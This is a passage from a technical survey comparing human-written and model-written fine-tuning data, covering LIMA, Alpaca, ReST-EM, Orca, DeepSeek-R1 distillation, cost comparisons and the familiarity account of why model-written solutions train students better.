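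Prompts, like answers, can be written by people or by models. ShareGPT pairs people's questions with a model's answers, while in Alpaca a model wrote almost everything. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) describes taking 453,889 instructions from conversations on a public chat site, discarding the original answers and having Llama 3.1 405B or Gemma 2 27B write new ones. ShareGPT's strong results may be due as much to the range of its questions as to ChatGPT's answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues list diversity among their explanations, along with size and answer length.

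### A thousand selected examples

The best-known case for human-written data is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 examples. The dataset combined 400 questions and answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit, 200 prompts and answers that the researchers wrote themselves, and 50 lightly edited examples from an academic collection. The researchers also trained a copy of LLaMA 65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowd workers compared answers to 300 new prompts and tended to prefer those of the resulting model, also called LIMA, to Alpaca's. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's on 65% of prompts and at least as good as GPT-4's on 43%.

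Zhou and colleagues explained this with their "superficial alignment hypothesis". Like Schulman, they held that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and they added that later training only teaches it which form of answer to use with people. If so, a few good examples are enough, which fits the flat curves in the Berkeley experiment.

People wrote LIMA's answers and a model wrote Alpaca's, but length could again explain much of the difference. LIMA's answers average about 690 tokens and Alpaca's about 65, so Alpaca has 52 times as many examples but only about five times as much answer text. A model trained on LIMA learned to write at length, and crowd workers tend to prefer longer answers.

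The group's further experiments separate the variables better because people wrote all the training data. They trained LLaMA 7B on 2,000 examples at a time and had ChatGPT grade the answers on a scale from 1 to 6. Strictly filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by half a point. The filter kept only top-scoring answers with at least ten net votes, between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, that didn't use the first person or refer to other answers. It therefore selected for length and an assistant-like tone as well as quality. Filtered Stack Exchange answers also beat wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples made no visible difference.

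A few added examples could improve a model substantially when they covered something its training data lacked. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when tested in long ones. Its developers then added 30 conversations, ten they wrote themselves and 20 they edited from Stack Exchange comments. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

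### Consistency of style

Zhou's group wrote their own answers in a consistent style, usually acknowledging the question before answering it, because early trials had shown that this improved the model. Large groups of human writers don't naturally write so consistently. *SCAR* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers tend to share a structure, with bullet points and similar linking phrases, while human answers vary from writer to writer in both structure and content. Asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5-Turbo reliably suggests merge sort or quicksort, while people sometimes suggest unusual ones such as Stooge sort, which is very slow. *SCAR* also found that both kinds of variation affect how well a model performs after fine-tuning.

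*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) had Mistral 7B rewrite human reference answers in its own words while keeping their content. Training on the rewritten answers worked better than training on the originals. One reason may be that SFT changes the model most on words it finds unlikely, so when an answer is in unfamiliar prose, much of the training effect goes to wording. If so, model-written answers have an advantage partly because they resemble the trained model's own writing, and developers can give human answers the same advantage by rewriting them.

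Differences between datasets shrink when the base model is better. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on the human-written Dolly and LIMA datasets and on a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers. People then rated the models' answers to 805 requests. They rated 97% of Llama's answers excellent after training on the GPT-4 data, and 91% after training on either human-written set. For Gemma, the figures were 96% for the GPT-4 data, 94% for Dolly and 91% for LIMA. The 15,000 Dolly examples and the 1,000 LIMA examples did about equally well.

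The same group also trained the models on the answers alone, without the prompts, so the training data had no examples of an answer fitting a request. Raters still called between 79% and 91% of the Llama models' answers excellent. For base models this capable, demonstrations seem mainly to show what an assistant's answer looks like, which both human-written and model-written ones can do. However, ratings this high can't distinguish good models from very good ones.

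### What a fixed sum buys

Most of these comparisons do not account for price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the results of spending the same amount of money on each kind of data. They used preference pairs rather than ordinary demonstrations. Each pair contains two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. They first did SFT on the preferred answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

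The group made its own synthetic pairs and took the human pairs from existing datasets. For each synthetic pair, an 8-billion-parameter model played both user and assistant and wrote two candidate final replies, and a larger model voted 32 times on which was better. The students were OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the tasks were helpful conversation and summarizing Reddit posts.

The researchers priced human data at $1.30 per example, based on another project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 45,000 examples. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for conversation and 1.94 cents for summaries. The table shows how many pairs each budget buys at those prices.

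| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

A model judge compared each student's answers with reference answers from a test set. With synthetic data, students came close to their best score after $200 to $400 and then stopped improving, and OLMo's win rate on conversation fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. With $1,000 of human data, students barely improved on their starting point. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results on conversation, but OLMo did not.

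On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. With $13,000 of human data, Llama's win rate was 59%, compared with 72% for its best synthetic run. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover.

Human-written data compares better per example than per dollar. Ten thousand human conversation pairs cost $13,000, while about the same number of synthetic ones cost $100. Llama and Qwen did better when trained on those 10,000 human pairs than on any synthetic set, including sets almost ten times as large. So each human example was more useful on that task, but nowhere near 130 times as useful.

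"Human data" means something unusual here, however. In HelpSteer3, the best human source for conversation, people supplied the judgments by comparing assistant-style responses under written guidelines. SHP, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by score, was the source whose answers certainly came from people, and it did worst. Students trained on it fell below their untrained starting point in all three model families, even when the researchers used only four serious question-and-answer forums and clear differences in score. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Reddit scores reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments don't sound like an assistant. Zhou's group avoided this problem by using general Reddit questions only as test prompts, because they did not trust the top answers.

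The design of the test may also favour synthetic data. Its conversation prompts and reference answers came from an Anthropic dataset. The researchers showed the generating model an example from the same dataset and filtered its output to match the dataset's lengths. Answer length probably didn't decide the results, since students trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers than those trained on human data and still won more often. But one model chose the better synthetic answers and another graded the students, so the two may share biases that people don't have. On 50 comparisons per task, the grading model agreed with each of two human raters 66% to 78% of the time. The two humans agreed with each other 80% of the time on conversation and 60% on summaries. The grader therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the people often disagreed, especially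 on summaries.

The $1.30 is roughly the cost of a worker's judgment, and writing an answer would take longer. The answers that Zhou's group wrote themselves averaged 334 tokens, or about 250 words. Someone writing 15 words a minute for $15 an hour would earn about $4 for one of them. Judging also made up almost all the cost of the synthetic data. Generating the conversation pairs cost $15.56 in computing, while collecting 32 votes on each pair cost $1,053 in total. A developer who only wanted demonstrations could have skipped the voting and paid about a hundredth of a cent for each, which would make human-written demonstrations tens of thousands of times more expensive.

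The researchers in this study spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on model outputs, and the mixture nearly always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Wang, Ivison and colleagues had found that mixtures did best, but they averaged over six skills, and mixing helps a model cover more of them, whereas each model here had a single task.

### Variety in model-written data

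Banerjee's group suspect that synthetic data stopped helping because one small model had written all of it, so each new example added less. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, January 2026) shows the same levelling-off in text classification. The team had Llama 3 70B write labelled examples for sorting texts by sentiment, topic, user intent or sarcasm, in up to 11 languages, including English, Telugu and Welsh. They trained smaller models on either these examples or human-labelled ones, repeating every run 20 times with different random samples.

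Up to about 100 examples, human and synthetic data worked equally well for fine-tuning. Beyond that, models trained on human data kept improving, while those trained on synthetic data levelled off. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% for less widely used languages and 5% for English and German. Results with human data also varied less from run to run. The researchers attribute the gap to the greater variety of the human texts, and say they did nothing to make the 70B model vary its output. The human examples also had an advantage because they came from the same datasets as the test questions.

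This was local imitation with short labels as answers, so it provides little evidence about how an assistant should reply to an open request. It does show that a modest amount of model-written data can be useful when human labels are scarce. With 50 synthetic examples, the small models on average did better than the 70B model that wrote them, and the advantage was largest in low-resource languages.

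Few researchers in 2025 and 2026 seem to have compared models with expert writers. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) comes closest, comparing 2,100 expert-written instructions in Russian with 78,000 written by DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The model-written instructions were more repetitive, more formal and less diverse, and their lengths often suggested that the model had misunderstood what kind of text a task called for. But the study used the synthetic set to train model judges and kept the expert set out of training, so it doesn't show how these differences would affect an assistant.

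### Regenerating a model's training data

A developer can sometimes obtain close approximations of another model's training demonstrations by prompting it. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generated both a request and a response. Many of these outputs closely resembled real training examples. Developers introduce such markers after pretraining, so the model associates them with its fine-tuning data.

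The group collected about 930,000 of these, cleaned them up with Gemini 2.5 and trained the OLMo 2 7B base model on them. They trained a second copy on the original 939,000 demonstrations. The table gives both models' percentage scores.

| Test | Original demonstrations | Regenerated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
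| BBH (reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| IFEval (obeying exact format instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The regenerated data matched the original to within a point, or beat it, on six of the eight tests, with about a third less text (850 million tokens against 1.3 billion). The large loss was on following instructions such as a word limit, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that too few of the regenerated examples covered them.

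This result doesn't rank human-written against model-written demonstrations, because it compares a copy with an original that itself mixed human and model writing. But it supports the Berkeley group's warning that private demonstrations give little lasting protection to a company that fine-tunes an off-the-shelf base model. The conditions were unusually favourable to copying, though. Teacher and student belonged to the same model family, which kept the knowledge mismatch small. The method also needs control over the markers around a conversation, which companies with closed models don't normally give users.

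Meta had already reported in its 2023 paper on Llama 2 that its fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those its annotators wrote by hand, and that it might do better to have people compare answers instead. *ALMA* (2024) went further, starting from the Llama 3 base model and fewer than 10,000 human-labelled seed examples, by its own estimate under 1% of the usual amount, and having the model generate the rest of its training data over 11 rounds. The result came close to Meta's own Llama 3 assistant on five benchmarks, though models did the scoring there too.

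By November 2026, developers could have models do most of the writing and use people for other parts of the work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes conversations of up to 32 turns that its developers generated with a simulated user. For some tasks involving long documents, outside vendors wrote the tasks and people wrote the grading criteria. An open-weights model then wrote several answers to each task, and a model judge graded the open-ended ones against those criteria. The developers also deleted answers in which the model had guessed at questions that needed live data or tools it didn't have, so that the student wouldn't learn to guess.

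## Human-written against model-written solutions where answers can be checked

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key, so filters such as Alpaca's could check only the form of an answer. But a math word problem usually has one correct number, and a programming exercise can come with tests, so a short program can mark thousands of answers with little computation. A developer can let a model try each problem many times, discard the failures and train on the remaining model-written solutions, whose final answers are correct.

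If the student itself writes the solutions, there is also less risk of teaching it to guess.

### Generate, check, retrain

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on Google's PaLM 2 models, using the 7,500 competition problems in MATH's training set and the 2,342 introductory programming problems in APPS. Each round of their method, ReST-EM, has four steps.

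1. The model writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 to each APPS exercise, with enough randomness that they differ. The prompt includes a few worked examples.
2. A script compares each final answer with the reference answer, or runs the program against the tests.
3. The researchers discard every failure and keep at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without this cap, easy problems would dominate the training set.
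4. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on what is left. The fine-tuned model then writes the solutions for the next round.

Training in step 4 raises the quantity

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where *D* is the set of generated solutions and *r* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong solutions drop out, so this is ordinary SFT on the correct ones. Step 4 returns to the original model each time to limit how far it drifts. When the researchers instead kept training the previous round's model, APPS scores were similar, but scores on HumanEval, which they had not trained on, were much worse.

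Accuracy rose by 5.9 points on MATH and 5.6 on APPS for a smaller PaLM 2 model, and by 6.3 and 6.4 points for the largest. Fine-tuning on the datasets' human-written solutions did substantially worse, especially with the largest model.

That comparison gives the model-written data an advantage, because it has several solutions per problem where the human data usually has one. So Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and trained on one solution to each, either the human one or a randomly chosen correct one from the model. The model-written solutions still gave better results. A smaller PaLM 2 model also did better when trained on the largest model's solutions than on human ones. They suggest that model-written solutions are closer to what a model would write, but they did not test this.

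Repeating the loop brought smaller gains. The largest model scored 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so the extra rounds helped a little. A second round on APPS, which has less than a third as many problems as MATH, lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept climbing, and the researchers suspect that the model was overfitting to a small set of them.

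### Human solutions against GPT-4's and Claude's

ReST-EM needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. A stronger model can also supply the solutions, as in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, from a group at the University of Adelaide. The group took five datasets with full human-written reasoning or code and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions. They then trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, both already fine-tuned as assistants, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH, or ECQA, a set of common-sense multiple-choice questions with written explanations. The coding sets were smaller, with 374 examples for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and 82 for HumanEval.

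| Student | Task | Before training | Human solutions | GPT-4 solutions | Claude solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Mistral 7B | ECQA | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Mistral 7B | MBPP | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral 7B | HumanEval | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
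| Llama 2 13B | MATH algebra | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | ECQA | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | MBPP | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | HumanEval | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

On GSM8K, training on 1,000 human solutions raised Mistral's score by 2.1 points, or about 28 of the 1,314 test problems, which could be chance. Training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it by 18.4 points, or about 242 problems. When the group later had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions, it warned in the instructions that some might be wrong, so it seems to have left GPT-4's mistakes in. The advantage over human solutions apparently did not depend on checking GPT-4's answers.

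Llama 2 benefited much less. On MBPP, its scores with the three sources were within one test problem of each other, and on HumanEval it solved one more problem with the human solutions than with Claude's. Human solutions did give the best scores in some tests on tasks other than the training task, mostly with Llama 2. For example, after training on GSM8K, Llama 2 scored 14.1% on algebra with the human solutions, 12.8% with GPT-4's and 11.0% with Claude's.

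But training on human solutions also harmed the models' other skills the most. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after it trained on human algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3% after it trained on GPT-4's. Llama 2's GSM8K score fell from 35.0% to 13.2% after it trained on the human explanations in ECQA, but rose to 37.9% after it trained on GPT-4's explanations.

### Familiar wording or more detail

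The Adelaide group's explanation is that model-written text is more familiar to the student. They measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average SFT loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Before training, Mistral's perplexity was 4.54 on the human GSM8K solutions and 2.20 on a set of GPT-4 solutions.

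A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 spells out more of the reasoning. Its GSM8K solutions average 180 tokens, compared with 129 for the human ones. To separate the two explanations, the group trained Mistral on several versions of the solutions to the same problems.

| Training text | Mistral's GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Human solutions | 43.4 |
| Human solutions, with GPT-4 adding detail but keeping the wording | 50.6 |
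| Human solutions, rewritten by Mistral | 51.0 |
| GPT-4 solutions, less predictable wording | 54.7 |
| Mistral's own attempts, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4 solutions, written step by step | 57.4 |
| GPT-4 solutions | 59.7 |
| GPT-4 solutions, more predictable wording | 60.0 |

Detail probably explains part of the 16-point gap between human and GPT-4 solutions, but not all of it. Training Mistral on human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded closed 7 of those points. The expanded solutions averaged 315 tokens, yet Mistral scored lower with them than with GPT-4's own shorter solutions.

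For the two rows about wording, the group had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions, then put the more predictable version of each in one set and the less predictable version in another. The reasoning was meant to be the same in both, so the 5-point difference is fair evidence that familiar wording matters. However, the less predictable set had a perplexity of 5.58, which made it less predictable to Mistral than the human solutions, and Mistral still scored 11 points higher after training on it instead of them. By this measure, familiarity explains about a third of the advantage, and something else in GPT-4's solutions explains the rest.

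The best support for familiarity comes from Mistral's own attempts, which GPT-4 corrected with as few changes as possible. The corrected solutions averaged 134 tokens across the five tasks, shorter than both GPT-4's solutions and Mistral's first attempts. Mistral learned almost as much from them as from GPT-4's solutions on GSM8K, and slightly more on algebra (31.4% against 30.2%). This shows that a student doesn't need solutions in GPT-4's own prose, though it may still depend on some of GPT-4's ability, since GPT-4 supplied the corrections.

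Two members of the group later found that perplexity can mislead. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025), Claude's direct answers to GSM8K had a lower perplexity for Mistral than step-by-step answers (1.96 against 2.09), but training on them gave a lower score (59.2% against 62.7%). The paper's replacement measure puts one of the student's own answers in the prompt as a sample of its style before computing perplexity. Choosing a generation method by this measure gave an average accuracy of 64.2% across the paper's tasks, a small gain over the 63.0% for the average method. No single answer style was best everywhere.

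### Later tests of the familiarity account

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained a small model on solutions with wrong final answers. They had Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, write many solutions to problems in MATH and GSM8K and sorted them by whether the answer was right. They then trained Gemma 2 2B, a base model, on one kind at a time. On GSM8K, the small model scored 29% after training on human-written solutions, 38% after correct model-written ones and 40% after wrong model-written ones. Each set had only 594 examples, because the larger model seldom got these problems wrong.

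Correctness may still matter, since a solution with a wrong final answer may have only one arithmetic mistake among several sound steps. Chandra and colleagues therefore had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas, and mixed these into the correct set.

| Training solutions for Gemma 2 2B | Loss before training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
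| Human | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model-written, correct answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| Correct set with 25% thoroughly flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| Correct set with 50% thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| Correct set with 75% thoroughly flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| All thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

All the model-written sets were about equally predictable to the student, but its accuracy fell from 23% to 8% as the reasoning got worse, so predictable text helps only if it contains something useful to learn. Each accuracy is the highest that run reached on a 500-problem test at any point in training, so differences of a point or two mean little.

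The same researchers had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. This raised the 2B student from 17% to 20% and Gemma 2 9B from 30% to 37%, above the 34% Gemma 2 9B reached with the 27B model's own correct solutions. So the human mathematics was good training material once a model had reworded it. But paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, so either a very small change in predictability has a large effect or perplexity doesn't measure most of what changed.

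Having a model reword human solutions has not always made them as effective for training as model-written ones. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition mathematicians to solve 50 hard problems and write down their thinking in detail, at about 3,000 tokens a solution. Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned on these solutions, solved between 3.9% and 5.5% of 256 competition problems, depending on which draft of the solutions was used. When fine-tuned instead on 50 solutions of similar length by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, it solved 19.3%. Having a model edit the human solutions raised the score to at most 10.0%.

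The Nvidia-led team suspects that their volunteers' differing styles were hard to learn from. They also noticed that people write up a solution after finding it and tend to put conclusions before the steps that led to them. But rearranging the human solutions into the order of discovery did not help.

### Rewriting the reference answer before training

If unfamiliar wording is part of the problem, the student model can rewrite each reference answer before training on it. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write its own response to each question, using the reference answer as a guide. For mathematics, a script compared the final answers, and the researchers kept the original solution if they differed. After training on GSM8K this way, the model scored 34.4%, compared with 31.9% after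 training on the original human solutions and 29.4% before training.

The larger benefit of rewriting was that the model kept more of its general ability. After training on the original GSM8K solutions, it won 23% of AlpacaEval comparisons, down from 66%. After training on its rewritten versions, it won 67%. GPT-4 was the judge, so some of that difference may be style, since a model trained on terse arithmetic will answer other requests tersely. Rewriting also helped when the original answers were model-written. The win rate was 65% with rewriting and 28% without it on Alpaca's data, and 62% and 22% on the human-written Dolly. The original answers apparently did harm because they differed from the student's own writing, whether a person or a model wrote them.

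*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rewrites with on-policy distillation. The student answers without seeing the reference, then learns from the probabilities assigned by a copy of the same model that can see it. This beat plain SFT on new tasks and caused less forgetting.

Small models are poor at rewriting, though. The Adelaide group found that only 24% of Mistral's rewritten algebra solutions still ended in the right answer. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters averaged 44.1% across four tasks after Shenfeld's method and 52.2% after plain SFT.

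Koh and colleagues instead used a slightly larger model from the same family for the rewriting and discarded every rewrite with a different final answer. The average rose to 56.4%. On a tool-use task, 96% to 99% of rewrites by stronger models from outside the family were correct, compared with 82% to 84% for same-family models, but students trained on the outside models' rewrites did no better and sometimes worse. Models had written many of the reference answers, so the study tests the effect of familiarity rather than human authorship.

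The same study compared three kinds of answer to identical mathematics problems, at equal total length: the full reasoning trace of DeepSeek's R1 model, R1's final solution without the trace, and the student's own solutions after checking. The student did best on mathematics, and kept most of its coding ability, when it trained on its own solutions.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A script that compares only final answers can accept a solution with faulty reasoning. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a student who must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. A programme with algebra but not geometry needs two of the three remaining courses, but Gemma 2 27B picked only one. There are three ways to pick either one or two courses from three, so its total of nine was still correct. The researchers closely read ten of its solutions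 with correct answers and found four fundamentally flawed. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that often 20% to 40% of solutions with correct answers contain at least one arithmetic error or inconsistency, and that such errors build up over repeated rounds of self-training.

Checking final answers is least reliable when a model can guess them. When the Adelaide group trained Mistral only on the model's own correct answers to ECQA's multiple-choice questions, Mistral scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% with human explanations. Many of the answers that passed the check did not follow from sound reasoning. Singh's group had a similar problem when they showed a model the right answer and asked for a solution that led to it. This produced many more solutions with correct answers and bad reasoning.

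### What people still supply

In most of these experiments, people wrote the problems, reference answers and tests, but models could write the solutions. The content of a reference solution can still be valuable even when its wording is not useful. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, a larger model produced better training data when it could see the reference solution than when it answered unaided, by 6 to 9 points on average. The exception was medicine, where the larger model probably knew the material already.

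Some recent methods also work without an answer key. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes Qwen 3 models that improved in mathematics, science and coding from questions alone, by writing several solutions and judging them with their own prompts. The paper warns that a model may accept wrong solutions and that training on them can reinforce its systematic mistakes. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B went from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after training on its own unchecked samples. Such samples don't show which programs work, so the training presumably made the model more consistent at things it could already do.

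A problem with a reliable answer is still very useful for teaching skills the student doesn't yet have. Each MATH problem could yield up to ten demonstrations in every round of ReST-EM, while a person usually writes one solution per problem.

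## Imitating explanations and reasoning instead of answers alone

Alpaca's answers averaged 65 tokens, so a student trained on them was shown little of the reasoning behind the teacher's conclusions. Since mid-2023, developers have also trained students on text that includes the teacher's reasoning, at first as explanations and later as full reasoning traces. They still use SFT with the same loss, so any improvement must come from the text, the amount of it or the base model.

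### Orca and Orca 2

Microsoft researchers released Orca in June 2023, a few weeks after the Berkeley paper. They agreed that earlier imitation models had copied style without reasoning, and they blamed short training answers. *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes their remedy, explanation tuning. They sent ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions from FLAN, a large collection of academic language tasks, with an added instruction such as "think step-by-step". They collected 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, about 115 times as many demonstrations as Alpaca had. They then trained LLaMA 13B, the base model of the larger Vicuna, on these answers. According to *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024), Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. It also beat Vicuna by 42% on AGIEval,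 a collection of admission, law and civil-service exams.

Mitra's group at Microsoft trained Orca 2 (November 2023) on explanations suited to each task. GPT-4 put five jumbled sentences of a story in the wrong order by default, but got the order right when the group told it to look for causes and effects and then for a likely opening sentence. The group sorted 1,448 tasks into 126 kinds so that one instruction could serve every task of a kind. Before training, they replaced these instructions with a single generic one, so the student model saw answers that used a well-chosen method but not the instructions to use it. They hoped the student would learn to choose a method itself. They also argued that a small model shouldn't always imitate a large one, since GPT-4 can sometimes answer directly where a 13B model needs to write out the steps.

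This produced 817,000 new demonstrations. Training the 13B model on all the data took about 80 hours on 32 A100 chips, or roughly 2,560 chip-hours, compared with 24 for Alpaca.

| Model (13B unless stated) | GSM8K | CRASS | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 25.1 | 61.3 | 49.1 | 6.64 |
| WizardLM | 48.6 | 67.9 | 42.8 | 6.36 |
| Orca | 26.5 | 90.2 | 53.8 | 5.92 |
| Orca 2 | 59.1 | 86.9 | 57.7 | 6.15 |
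| ChatGPT (size unpublished) | 79.4 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 8.01 |

LLaMA 2 Chat, WizardLM and Orca 2 share a base model, so the differences among them come from later training. The GSM8K gain is the least impressive. Orca 2's data included about 160,000 maths problems, some of them from GSM8K's own training set, so this was close to local imitation. The original Orca, which was built on the older LLaMA and trained without those problems, scored 26.5 on GSM8K. Both Orcas matched ChatGPT on CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning. This is better evidence because Microsoft hadn't knowingly trained on CRASS.

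On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, Orca 2 remained 11 points behind ChatGPT. Meta had reported a score of 54.8 for LLaMA 2 13B with solved examples in the prompt, so training on millions of explained answers may have added only about 3 points.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended conversations, Orca 2 scored lower than both related models, although it beat them on every reasoning test. Vicuna, by contrast, was relatively strong on MT-Bench and weaker on reasoning.

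Mitra and colleagues thought the Berkeley result still partly applied to their work. They wrote that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily teach new knowledge and that a student model's pretraining limits what it can do.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

Explanations such as Orca's are tidy accounts of a solution, whereas reasoning models write messier text, often thousands of tokens long, in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its own by reinforcement learning on its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3. In the simplest version, the model was rewarded for a correct final answer in the required format and was given no examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong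 high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its reasoning grew steadily longer.

DeepSeek then used R1's output to train much smaller models by SFT alone. It sampled several traces per problem, kept the correct ones, and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left 804,745 demonstrations, about half of them maths and a quarter code, averaging 5,355 tokens each. The set totalled about 4.3 billion tokens, 29 times the largest Berkeley training set. Creating the data took about 5,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $10,000. DeepSeek trained the smaller models for two or three passes over the data.

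| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student: Qwen 2.5 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student: Qwen 2.5 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student: Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student: Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

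GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. The 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but only 9 points above chance on GPQA. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that distillation saved several times the pretraining computation on GPQA and orders of magnitude more than that on MATH.

Calculating the share of the gap closed, as was done earlier for the Berkeley students, gives a similar picture for the 32B student. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the chat version of Qwen 2.5 32B at 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on GPQA. Relative to those scores, DeepSeek's student closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME and 58% on GPQA. In the Berkeley experiment, broad data closed none of the gap on any comparable test.

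The students differ in more than size. The two smallest started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, which probably helped them on AIME. Scores also depend on who runs the test. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested the 7B student and got 51.3 on AIME, close to DeepSeek's figure, but only 33.2 on GPQA, 16 points below DeepSeek's.

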